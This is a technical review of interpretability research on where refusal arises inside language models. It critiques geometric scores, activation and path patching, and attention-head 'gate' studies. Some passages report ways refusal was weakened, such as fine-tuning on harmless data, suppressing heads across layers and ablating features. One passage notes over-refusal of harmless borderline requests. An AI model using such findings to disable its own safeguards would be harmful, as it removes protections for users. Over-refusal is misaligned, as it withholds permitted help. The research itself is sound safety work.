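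### Ten checkpoints in two groups

Das and colleagues report enough data for this comparison. They measured three kinds of behaviour in five pairs of base and aligned checkpoints: the share of disallowed requests a model complied with, the quality of its refusals, and its helpfulness on harmless tasks. Each cell gives the base model's value first, then the aligned model's.

| Model | SPINAL score | Harmful compliance | Refusal quality | Helpfulness |
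|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.421, 0.779 | 0.24, 0.08 | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.70, 0.72 |
| Gemma | 0.402, 0.731 | 0.22, 0.11 | 0.54, 0.84 | 0.74, 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 0.456, 0.705 | 0.20, 0.14 | 0.56, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.83 |
| DeepSeek | 0.438, 0.681 | 0.26, 0.18 | 0.48, 0.78 | 0.84, 0.86 |
| Qwen | 0.431, 0.665 | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.46, 0.76 | 0.86, 0.88 |

They treat the ten checkpoints as separate points and calculate Spearman correlations, which compare only the rank order of two quantities. The score has a correlation of −0.85 with harmful compliance and 0.89 with refusal quality.

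Pooling two groups in this way can produce misleading correlations. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* illustrates this with two clusters that differ on both variables, and *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* warns against merging data from different conditions before calculating a correlation. The ten checkpoints combine two such groups. Every aligned model has a higher score than every base model, and all but one of the aligned models comply less than every base model. The exception is the aligned Qwen, whose compliance of 0.22 equals that of the base Gemma and exceeds that of the base Llama 3.

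We can work out how large a correlation the grouping would produce by itself. Suppose the five base models hold ranks 1 to 5 on the score and 6 to 10 on compliance, the aligned models hold the opposite ranks, and the order within each group is random. Each group's mean rank is then 2.5 away from the overall mean of 5.5, in opposite directions on the two measures. The expected correlation is:

$$\frac{10 \times (-2.5 \times 2.5)}{82.5} = -0.76$$

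Even if the order within each group ran entirely against the hypothesis, the rank correlation across the ten models would still be −0.52. The reported −0.85 is only a little stronger than we would expect from a score that just separates base models from aligned ones.

Das and colleagues tested whether the correlations could be due to chance by shuffling the labels across all ten checkpoints, which gave *p* = 0.003 for compliance and 0.001 for refusal quality. But this also mixes aligned models with base models, so the test mostly confirms that the two groups differ. Shuffling the behaviour only within each group gives 14,400 arrangements. About 6% of them produce a correlation with compliance at least as strong as the observed one, and about 7% do so for refusal quality.

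The correlations without pooling are:

| Comparison | Score and harmful compliance | Score and refusal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Five base models | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Five aligned models | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Changes within the five pairs | −0.8 | 0.4 |

Five points are weak evidence for or against a relationship. The result for base models does not rule one out, especially as their scores span only 0.054. But the result for aligned models deserves some weight, because five items would fall into a predicted order by chance only one time in 120.

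However, the correlation between score and helpfulness among the aligned models is also −1.0, so the model with the highest score is the least helpful. The base models of the five families already had the same order of helpfulness. The score may therefore reflect some lasting difference between the families, such as size or training data, that also affects how cautious they become.

Looking at changes within pairs removes differences that stay constant within a family. The rise in score correlates at about 0.8 with the fall in harmful compliance, which is the best evidence in these data for a link beyond the grouping. But with five pairs, a correlation this strong in the predicted direction would arise by chance about one time in 15. The correlation also isn't independent of the result for aligned models, because the base scores are so similar that the families rank in the same order by rise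 in score as by aligned score.

Even a perfect correlation between the changes would not rule out a common cause. Some developers may have trained their models harder on safety, which would change both geometry and behaviour more in those families. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the two models in a pair may differ in data, computing power and training schedule as well as in the objective. They describe the behavioural comparison as a secondary check that lacks statistical power, and say a proper study would need dozens of pairs.

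### What the score contains

The correlation also depends on what the score measures. For Phi-2, the alignment difference, smoothness and gradient share contribute 0.074, 0.176 and 0.193 under their stated weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. These add up to about 0.44, but the reported score is 0.779. Errors in smoothness or the gradient share can't explain the gap, because neither can exceed 1, and setting both to 1 raises the total to only 0.57.

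Applying the same weights to the other aligned models gives 0.42 for Gemma, 0.41 for Llama 3, 0.40 for DeepSeek and 0.39 for Qwen. The order matches that of the reported scores, so the rank correlation among aligned models is unchanged. But all five values are now below 0.456, the score reported for the *base* Llama 3. Whether the aligned and base models have separate ranges of scores therefore depends on how Das and colleagues scored the base models.

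It is unclear how the base models' scores were calculated, because two of the three terms have no obvious meaning for a base model. The alignment difference compares an aligned model with its base, so it is zero for the base itself. The gradient share comes from the logs of the DPO run, which the base model never went through. The third term, smoothness, can contribute at most 0.2. Even if we give each base model the gradient share of its aligned partner, the highest possible score is 0.39, but all five reported base scores are above 0.40.

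An appendix defines the score differently. It weights the components equally and measures each one relative to the median of the models being compared. About half the models would then score zero or less on each component, which is hard to reconcile with ten scores between 0.40 and 0.78.

A score that includes the alignment difference also separates the groups partly by definition. The difference is zero for a model compared with itself and positive for all five aligned models, so it raises their scores regardless of how they behave.

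### Randomising the last layers

Das and colleagues also changed a model and measured the effect. They replaced layers 21 to 30 of the aligned Phi-2 with random values and compared the result with the original model and two versions trained in other ways.

| Version of Phi-2 | Alignment difference | SPINAL score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.184 | 0.779 |
| DPO, layers 21–30 randomised | 0.051 | 0.312 |
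| Reward modelling without DPO | 0.063 | 0.408 |
| Uniform fine-tuning of all layers | 0.077 | 0.453 |

Randomising the layers largely removed the geometric signature. Das and colleagues describe this effect as causal, and it is, but it is an effect on the geometry and does not show that the layers cause refusal. They calculate the signature from the activations of nearly the same layers, so random weights there would disturb it even if the layers had nothing to do with refusal. They report no measure of refusal for the randomised model.

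Measuring refusal in the version with ten random layers would not have helped much, since that model probably cannot write a coherent answer. Measuring it in the other two versions could have been more informative. If either of them refused harmful requests as well as the DPO version did, refusal would not need the signature. If both refused poorly, the common cause would still be a possible explanation, but the hypothesis would have passed a test it could have failed. Das and colleagues do not report how these two versions behaved either.

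Two control tests in the unfinished table are relevant to this question. One would disturb the last layers and check whether this harms behaviour more than disturbing early layers does. The other would shuffle the rows of the activation matrix to destroy its structure, but this cannot work for the spectral exponent because reordering rows does not change the singular values.

Comparisons with random networks matter for geometric measures in general. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes and other common methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper proposes testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

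Das and colleagues call SPINAL a diagnostic, not a causal proof, and do not claim that changing only the last layers would create or remove aligned behaviour. They propose three experiments that could test this: swapping activations between the two checkpoints, weakening or strengthening the last layers, and repeating the training with updates confined to those layers or kept out of them. They note that the model may express alignment in a different place from where it learned it.

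### A late layer may only display the decision

Even if the common cause were removed and the geometry of a late layer still varied with refusal from prompt to prompt, the layer might only carry a result that earlier layers had computed, as layer 3 does in the toy model.

Kompella and Mahajan found that, in a mixture-of-experts model, the change that accompanies refusal was largest at the last layer, 18, but adding the harm direction stopped being effective beyond layers 11 and 12. A researcher who looked only for the strongest signal would have picked layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan steered the model during generation, though, so their result may apply less to a single pass over a prompt, which is what SPINAL measures.

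A late layer may also determine how a refusal is worded. When Khindkar and Povarova removed harmful-content features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the outputs shifted from first-person refusals, such as "I cannot provide instructions", to third-person warnings. Removing them also raised compliance with questions about the model itself, which involve no harmful content, by 0.65 on their five-point scale, though the interval is wide (0.05 to 1.35). Both findings are consistent with layer 31 helping to phrase refusals of any kind.

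Sometimes the layers with the strongest signal also have the largest effect. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) studies models that accept images and sometimes decline to answer even though the answer is visible in the picture. Suppressing the refusal signal one layer at a time had little effect in early layers and much more in late ones, where the signal was also strongest. This is evidence that late layers influence refusal in those models, but weaker evidence that the decision arises there, because few layers remain to undo a change made near the output.

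### Geometry that reflects the form of a prompt

Geometry can also differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on new datasets. For example, the accuracy of one classifier for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on one set of harmful prompts and 41.7% on another.

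To test what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts with harmless content but the same grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier labelled only 20.6% of these rewritten prompts from one dataset as harmless. After a second rewrite changed the phrasing but kept the harmless content, it labelled 96.0% as harmless. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without access to the model, also usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original task.

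A classifier uses whatever most easily distinguishes its two sets of training prompts, and these experiments show that here it was mostly the phrasing. The models may well represent harm too. The geometric measures in SPINAL have a related problem. They are based mostly on harmless prompts, and aligned models have also learned how to begin an ordinary answer. If this makes their predictions settle sooner, the Fisher–Rao distances will shrink even on prompts that the model has no reason to refuse.

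Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, separate the form of a prompt from refusal in Qwen3.5-VL-27B, a 64-layer model that accepts text and images. They presented 108 harmful propositions as statements, as questions, and as questions followed by "Yes", which endorses the proposition again. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions with "Yes". Form therefore affects refusal, so the layers that distinguish the forms might also be the ones that determine whether the model refuses.

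A simple classifier identified the form of at least 323 of the 324 prompts at every layer, including the first. Refusal became predictable in much later layers. Xu and colleagues measured how well each layer's refusal direction ranked refused prompts above answered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score first passed 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 in layers 50 to 55.

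Even perfect knowledge of a prompt's form is not enough to predict refusal. The model answered 76 of the 108 statements and refused the other 32, though the two groups do not differ in form. A classifier given only the form of each prompt would score about 0.65 on the same scale. Xu and colleagues conclude that separation between the forms cannot by itself explain refusal.

They also intervened, using 13 propositions that the model refused only as statements. They ran the version with "Yes" but replaced the states at its last two token positions with those from the statement, one layer at a time. They then measured how much each replacement reduced the difference between the two versions' logits for the first word of the answer.

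| Layer | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 1–24 | at most 3% |
| 33 | 13% |
| 37 | 40% |
| 45 | 47% |
| 52 | 88% |

At layer 33, refusal was already highly predictable, but replacing those two states had little effect. The early layers may still play a part, because the intervention left earlier token positions untouched and later layers can read from them. In a separate test at layer 52, replacing all 22 positions from the punctuation mark onwards removed refusal in all seven cases.

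### Choosing candidates, monitoring and ruling out

A measure that can't show which layers cause refusal can still help researchers choose which layers to test. Testing every layer by intervention requires generating and grading many answers per layer, while a geometric profile of the whole network takes one pass over a few hundred prompts. Researchers can start with the layers that stand out in the profile and test some that don't as controls.

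However, the profile may be a poor guide to where an intervention will work. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) tracks the depths at which a model builds up a concept and proposes intervening in the middle of that range. The study preregistered this prediction, but the results did not support it.

A measure can be useful for monitoring without being a cause of the behaviour. Das and colleagues suggest checking the geometry after developers merge, compress or retrain a model, and testing its behaviour more thoroughly if the pattern has changed. This works only while geometry and behaviour remain correlated. A new training method could change that relationship, since Sinha and colleagues found that DPO and KTO moved separability in opposite directions in two of their three models. Das and colleagues also describe a model with a high score that began to refuse a request for help breaking into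 a phone and then partly complied.

Correlations are more useful when measured across many models. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) points out that other sciences rely on correlations, such as the link geneticists found between red hair and tolerance of painkillers, and applies the same approach to populations of models. Doing this for refusal would require many training runs that differ only in how much safety training they contain.

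Observation can also rule out some hypotheses. Suppose the residual stream after layer 10 is identical in both checkpoints, at every token position, for a prompt that only the trained model refuses. Then changes to the weights after layer 10 must cause the refusal on that prompt. A difference at layer 11 would not show that the change there causes refusal, because it might be unrelated. To find out, researchers have to copy the state from one checkpoint into the other and see whether that changes if the model refuses.

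## What swapping activations between runs or models shows

Unlike geometric measures, activation patching intervenes on the model. If swapping activations between two runs changes whether the model refuses, the swapped activations caused the change. What this implies about a layer depends on how much the researchers replaced and how close to the output the replacement was. Some of the largest effects come from patches that replaced so much, or were so close to the output, that they were almost certain to change the response.

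### The procedure and the normalised effect

In a patching experiment, researchers replace activations in a base run with activations from a donor run. They often measure refusal by the refusal margin $m$, which is the logit of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token, just before the model begins its answer. A positive margin means that the model leans towards refusing.

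Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, express the effect of patching layer $l$ as a share of the difference between the two runs:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(l) = \frac{m^{(l)} - m^{\mathrm{base}}}{m^{\mathrm{donor}} - m^{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $m^{(l)}$ is the margin of the base run after the patch. Suppose the base run has a margin of −2 and the donor run a margin of 4. A patch that raises the base margin to 1 then has an effect of 0.5. An effect above 1 means the patched margin overshoots the donor's, and a negative effect means it moves away from the donor's. If the two runs have nearly equal margins, the denominator is close to zero and small fluctuations can look like large effects. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses the same formula for its patches between prompts.

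A patch can also leave a behaviour unchanged at a place that matters for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives several reasons: the donor's activations may not fit the rest of the base run, a redundant circuit may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on a subspace that a single activation vector does not capture.

### Why patching the last layer must work

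After the last layer $L$, only a normalisation step and the output matrix $W$ remain. They turn the residual stream at one position into logits for the next token:

$$z = W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

This formula depends only on $h_L$ at the final position. Replacing that state with the donor's therefore gives the donor's logits, so the effect is exactly 1 for any two prompts in any transformer, whatever its last layer does. When the donor state comes from another checkpoint, the base model applies its own normalisation and output matrix to it, so the effect can differ from 1, but only to the extent that training changed those two parts.

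Patching the final position before the first layer usually has an effect close to zero. At that point, the residual stream at each position represents only the token there, and chat prompts usually end with the same template tokens, so the final position starts in the same state in both runs. The effect of patching this single position therefore starts near 0 at the first layer and ends near 1 at the last. It tends to rise in between because a later patch contains more of the donor's computation and leaves fewer layers of the base run to act on it.

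The table shows the effect of such patches in three hypothetical 32-layer models, assuming the layers' contributions to the margin are additive.

| Where the difference between the runs arises | After layer 8 | After layer 16 | After layer 31 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in layer 10 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equally in all layers | 25% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Only in layer 32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

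The last column is the same for all three models, so a successful patch after the last layer cannot distinguish them. The increase from one layer to the next can distinguish them, but it is only a rough guide in a real network, because a patch also changes what later layers compute.

For this reason, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) were not surprised to find strong effects in late layers, right before the prediction, when they used patching to trace factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They were more interested in a second site, earlier in the network, at the last token of the subject's name. Xu and colleagues' patches had far more effect at layer 52 than at layer 33, which also fits the expected curve.

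Patching every position at once, between two prompts of equal length in one model, is even less informative. The layers after the patch receive exactly what they received in the donor run, so they must produce the donor's output, and the effect is 1 at every depth.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions not to use a certain word, shows how much the result can depend on the type of patch. When a model had obeyed, replacing its residual stream with the one from a run without the instruction raised the probability of the forbidden word. Patching a single position changed the probability by less than 0.01 up to layer 17, but by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Replacing only a layer's attention output never changed it by more than 0.10. The paper concludes that layers 20 to 27 carry the difference between obeying and disobeying, which is right if "carry" refers to the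 residual stream, the running total of the outputs of all layers so far.

Similarly, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trained a model not to adopt wrong answers suggested in the prompt. On prompts that only the trained model had answered correctly, patching its activations into the untrained model at layer 26 alone reproduced 78% of the gain in accuracy. The paper takes this as evidence of a concentrated mechanism. But the residual stream after layer 26 also contains the contributions of all earlier layers, so the mechanism could still involve many of them.

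The curve does not always rise. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped states between base and fine-tuned checkpoints in a task unrelated to refusal. In one test, base states from layers 14 to 20 fully restored the base model's behaviour in the fine-tuned model, but states from layers 24 to 32 restored only part of it, even when the patch covered all positions. The two checkpoints have different final normalisation and output layers, which limits what a late patch can transfer. Patching fine-tuned states into the base model at layer 12 lowered its score to −0.48, below the fine-tuned model's own score of −0.04, so a patched model can behave in ways that neither checkpoint does.

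These predictions give researchers a simple way to check their code. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patches in one model, StableLM-2, seemed to work at every layer, with effects even above 1. This happened because the layer numbering was mismatched, so the patch inserted an almost final state at every layer.

### Restoring refusal at the final layer

Guo and colleagues studied why safety-trained models often stop refusing after further training on harmless data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, until it complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. They then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions, and its compliance rate on harmful requests rose to 59.6%. A version trained to refuse with DPO changed in much the same way.

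For each harmful prompt, Guo and colleagues copied the residual stream at the first answer position from the safety-trained checkpoint into the fine-tuned one. The patch restored more of the refusal margin at deeper layers, up to 96.9% at the final layer. Patching the final layer in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned checkpoint into the safety-trained one, made the safety-trained model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is "the dominant cause of the behavioral change".

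The patch would have given almost the same result even if the final layer had not changed. It replaces the fine-tuned model's final state with that of a model that refuses, leaving only the output step to run. Fine-tuning could have changed that step, which may account for the missing 3.1%. The reverse patch is no more informative. The fine-tuned model already had a negative margin, so its final state had to produce one in the safety-trained model too.

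The rise between the second-to-last layer and the last would be better evidence. If patching after layer 31 restored little refusal and patching after layer 32 restored nearly all of it, then layer 32 of the fine-tuned model must be failing to turn a normal state into a refusal. That would be a finding about layer 32, although the fault could also lie in what the layer reads from other positions. Guo and colleagues plot the whole curve but base their conclusion on the final value. They could also have patched only what layer 32 adds to the residual stream, or transplanted its weights.

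Their other evidence is more informative about the location. They measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in each group of weights, using the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix (the average outer product of the gradients). After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in the last MLP's output weights. The same measure rose only 1.2-fold for science questions.

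Part of this rise probably occurred because the model stopped refusing. The gradient in the formula Labunets uses is zero when the model gives the refusal token a probability of 1. A model that always refuses is therefore insensitive in every layer, and it becomes more sensitive once it stops refusing, wherever in the model the change took place. This can also explain why safety training had lowered the sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers, especially as the test prompts came from the safety-training data. It does not explain why the fine-tuning raised the sensitivity in the last layers while lowering it further in the middle ones. That contrast suggests that something particular happened near the output.

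The logit lens also points to a change in earlier layers. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusal tokens still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for compliance tokens began to grow earlier than it had before fine-tuning and ended up higher. So the model still had the refusal signal, but the compliance signal was already stronger before the last layer.

Refusal was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero, and starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered it from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues see this as further evidence that the internal representations survive. The prefix result is weak evidence for that, because any model trained on a lot of text tends to continue an apology as a refusal. Neither result shows which layer changed.

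### Layer 8 of a small model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reaches the opposite conclusion about depth. The study compares Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with its instruction-tuned version. It uses 80 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, it calculates how much more probable a model finds the preferred answer:

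$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Chaudhury copied the tuned model's states into the base model one layer at a time and found that the middle layers raised this margin most. Chaudhury concludes that preference training places alignment in a narrow band of layers, with layer 8 as the main site.

The pair of models is not well suited to that conclusion. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned, but labels it a DPO model in a figure and draws conclusions about preference training. Even if the developers used both methods, comparing the first and last checkpoints cannot separate their effects. The answer pairs also cover helpfulness in general, so the result is only partly about refusal.

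The claim about layer 8 is based on a LASSO regression, which uses a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The regression uses the distance between the two models' activations at each layer to predict the gain from patching. The coefficient was −0.18 for layer 8 and zero for all other layers. The negative sign means that answer pairs with a larger difference at layer 8 had a smaller gain. We would expect the opposite if the change at layer 8 produced the alignment.

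LASSO's selection of one layer out of 16 is also limited evidence that this layer matters more than its neighbours. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so the distances at layers 7, 8 and 9 are likely to rise and fall together. LASSO tends to keep one of a group of correlated predictors and drop the others, and with 80 data points, chance may decide which one it keeps. Chaudhury found a large effect from patching layer 9, even though its coefficient was zero. The patch raised the margin by 160.3 on average, and keeping only the four main components of the activations gave almost the same gain.

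Chaudhury ran several useful controls. Patching in random noise had almost no effect, so not every disturbance favours the preferred answer. Copying the base model's own states back into it also had almost no effect, as expected. Mixing base and tuned states gave larger gains as the share of the tuned state increased. Patching base states into the tuned model hardly changed it. Chaudhury takes this to mean that alignment information flows one way. In the terms used earlier, the tuned states would be sufficient to raise the margin but not necessary to keep it high in the tuned model.

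The reverse control also raises a problem. After the last layer, a full patch gives each model roughly the other's output, so patching in the two directions should have roughly equal and opposite effects. If both effects are small there, the two models must have similar margins on these answer pairs. A gain of 160 from a middle layer would then push the base model's margin far beyond the tuned model's, as in the hybrids of *Represented but misread*, and would be a poor measure of what the tuned model does at that layer. Dividing the gains by the difference between the models' margins would have shown whether this happened. Another useful control would have been to patch in the tuned model's states from an unrelated prompt, which resemble real activations more closely than noise does.

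### Patching only what a layer adds

Layer-output patching avoids the problem with patching the running total. It can fail even at the last layer, so its success there is informative.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, use both kinds of patch in a mediation analysis of six Qwen and Llama models. They insert activations from a harmless prompt into a run on a similar harmful one. Their outcome is the distance between two distributions over the next token, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With $P_1$ and $P_0$ for the distributions on the harmful and harmless prompts, and $P_1^*(M)$ for the harmful run after replacing component $M$, they define the indirect effect as:

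$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_1 - P_0 \rVert - \lVert P_1^*(M) - P_0 \rVert$$

A positive value means the patch moved the output closer to the harmless run's output. For whole layers, they report values near zero in the middle of the network, positive values in late layers and a negative value at the last layer of every model. They infer that the late layers produce a signal and that the last layer acts as a gate, where this signal determines whether the model produces harmful content or refuses.

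This pattern can't come from the intervention they describe. They write that they replaced the hidden states at all positions after a layer. For prompts of equal length, this makes the rest of the run identical to the harmless run, so $P_1^*(M) = P_0$ and the indirect effect should be at its maximum at every layer. In one of their example pairs, the two prompts have the same number of words, and one asks for a tutorial on making a bomb while the other asks for one on making a book. The effect for this pair should have been the same at every layer, but it was 0.26 at layer 22 and −0.08 at the last layer, 27. Mismatched positions or an error in the layer numbering could explain this. Either way, the negative value is not good evidence of a gate.

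Their patches of single components avoid this objection, because replacing one MLP's output does not determine the result in advance. The late MLPs had positive effects of about 0.15 in Qwen 2.5 7B and its instruction-tuned version but only 0.01 in Llama 3.2 3B, while most attention parts had effects near zero. These results may still share whatever error affected the layer results. The distance measure is also affected by any change in the next token, whether or not it concerns refusal. For the bomb prompt, the most likely first token changed from "calor" to "shelter", and neither word would normally begin a refusal or a tutorial.

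Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, also find that late MLPs matter, and they have more evidence. They studied 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each step through the network, they used the logit lens to measure how strongly the residual stream favoured refusal tokens over compliance tokens. They defined the contribution of each MLP or attention component to refusal as the change in this score when the component adds its output. They then subtracted the average contribution on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

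By this measure, the MLPs' total contribution was larger after training in all 18 pairs, and the attention parts' total contribution was larger in 12. The last quarter of the network accounted for 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions in the median base model, compared with 64% in the median tuned model. Probes could already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base models, and training did not consistently improve this. The tuned models seem to differ from the base models mainly in how they use the information.

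These measurements are somewhat biased towards late layers. The logit lens counts only what the output matrix can decode directly from a layer's output, so it misses an early layer whose output is essential to a later one. The main comparison also used a chat template for the tuned models but not for the base models. When Weng and colleagues gave both models in each of six pairs the same input, the MLPs still contributed more after training, but the distribution across layers varied from model to model.

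### Following a path between components

Patching a layer's output shows that the layer affects refusal, but the effect might reach the model's final output through several paths. Path patching isolates one path by changing an early component's output for only one later component, while all others receive the original value. Suppose we patch layer 1's output from the harmful run into the harmless run in the original toy model, where layer 3 backs up layer 2. If only layer 2 receives the new value, it writes $r = 2$ and the model refuses. If only layer 3 receives it, that layer writes $b = 2$ and the model also refuses. Either path is therefore enough to cause refusal, which an ordinary patch of layer 1 would not show.

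Weng and colleagues used a related test that blocks a path. They patched attention outputs in earlier layers, which shifted the score for refusal tokens, and then reset the outputs of later MLPs to their original values. The reset removed much of the shift, and considerably more than resetting a matched set of later attention outputs did. A large part of the effect of earlier attention on the refusal score therefore passes through later MLPs. Because this effect involves a sequence of components, neither "refusal is in the early layers" nor "refusal is in the late layers" describes it well. The test measures the score for refusal tokens, not the answers that the models write.

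Researchers can also patch single attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compared pairs of prompts that differ in a single word to look for heads that detect harm and heads that write refusals. They defined detection heads as those that attend more to this word when it makes the request harmful, and refusal heads as those whose output points most strongly along the refusal direction.

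They then swapped only the detection heads' output between the two prompts in each pair and measured the refusal heads' output along that direction. The table shows the share of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that each swap accounted for.

| Model | Harmless output into harmful run | Harmful output into harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
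| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

Supplying the signal had a larger effect than removing it in all six models. We would expect this if several routes lead to the refusal heads, because the others still work when one is missing. In Llama 3, removing the detection heads' signal made almost no difference. Chu and colleagues suggest that the pathway in this model is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads.

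Everything before the detection heads stayed the same in the swaps, which rules out something earlier in the network driving both kinds of head separately. But the swaps measured the activity of the refusal heads, and a model may refuse without them. In a separate test, Chu and colleagues strengthened the heads, and in some models certain MLP neurons too. This raised the average share of safe answers under one type of attack from 43.2% to 69.7%. It also made five of the six models refuse harmless borderline requests more often, so part of the gain may come from general caution.

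### Gate and amplifier heads

Frank (2026), *How Alignment Routes*, is the most careful study of single heads, and it shows how different kinds of evidence can disagree. Frank asks which components turn the detection of a sensitive topic into refusal. He proposes that a *gate*, an attention head in the middle of the network, starts the process, and that *amplifiers*, later heads, strengthen the signal. He ran the full analysis on three models, using 120 pairs of a sensitive prompt and a matched control. In one pair, for example, the sensitive prompt is a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the control is a question about what happened at the Berlin Wall that year.

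Frank begins with attribution, which measures how much each head writes directly towards refusal tokens, without any intervention. In Qwen3 8B, head 17 in layer 17 ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads and contributed less than 1%. Frank later identified this head as the gate, so a search based on attribution alone would have missed it.

Frank next intervened on single heads and measured how probable the answer to the control prompt became. Frank first weakened the part of each head's output that represents the sensitive topic, which singled out heads in layers 22 and 23. Frank then swapped the activations of the ten highest-ranked heads between the two prompts of a pair, in both directions, to test necessity and sufficiency. Head 17 in layer 17 scored highest on the two combined, above all 10,000 scores that Frank obtained by randomly reversing the signs of the effects. The swaps covered only ten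 heads, so others could still score higher.

At the third level, Frank tested whether later heads depend on the gate by setting the gate's output to zero and measuring the direct contribution of selected later heads to refusal.

| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
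| Gemma 2 2B | layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The percentages are shares of the difference between the sensitive and control prompts. In a smaller check on Qwen3 8B with 20 pairs, removing the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. The gate's effect is therefore specific but not large. One later head in each model contributed more after the gate was removed. In Phi-4-mini, this was the head that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier. The increase looks more like self-repair than an amplifier losing its input.

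At the fourth level, Frank tested what the models write. Human raters judged 198 of Phi-4-mini's answers to harmful requests, 33 for each condition, without knowing which heads Frank had suppressed.

| Heads suppressed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
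| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

The model refused almost as often without its gate. Suppressing a group of heads within one layer also made little difference, although with so few answers a drop of up to 24 percentage points remains possible. Only the groups spread across layers had a clear effect. No condition suppressed ten random heads, but the group of 26 partly makes up for this because it was larger and had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, a similar intervention reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, even though the gate affected later heads.

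The Qwen3 8B results are weaker evidence about refusal than the term "gate" suggests. The model refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts, most of them about Tiananmen Square. The swaps measured the probability of the control's answer, so they could also detect a head that leads to evasive or one-sided answers. Attention is also only part of the process, since the MLPs made about 23% of the direct contribution to refusal on the varied prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic.

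Frank also screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion weights, but did not test later heads or written answers in them. The most important head in each had a necessity of 1.0% to 4.7%. In its conference abstract, *How Alignment Routes* reports the same motif in twelve models and calls the gate causally necessary. The October 2026 version says that the nine screens only identify candidates. This caution is justified, because Phi-4-mini refused 32 of 33 requests even without its gate.

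An effect of 1% in layer 17 of one model deserves more weight than an effect of 96.9% in the last layer of another. The larger effect came from replacing everything the model had computed at that position, while the smaller one came from replacing the output of one head among 1,152 and could easily have been zero.

### Refusal in a production model

All of these models have openly available weights, and most are small. The best-known study of a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who used circuit tracing to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs made of more interpretable features, graphed how these features influence one another on a single prompt, and tested the graph by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

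For harmful requests, they found features for specific dangers that feed into a general "harmful request" feature, which promotes refusal. They believe that fine-tuning built this general feature out of the specific ones. They also found that the model tends to decline questions by default, and that features for familiar names suppress this tendency. When they activated "known answer" features for a made-up person, the model stopped declining and invented an answer.

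These interventions support a causal sequence from detection to refusal, much like the one in the smaller models, but they do not tie it to particular layers. A feature in this method reads from one layer and can write to every later layer, so it does not act at a single depth in the graph. Each graph also describes a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

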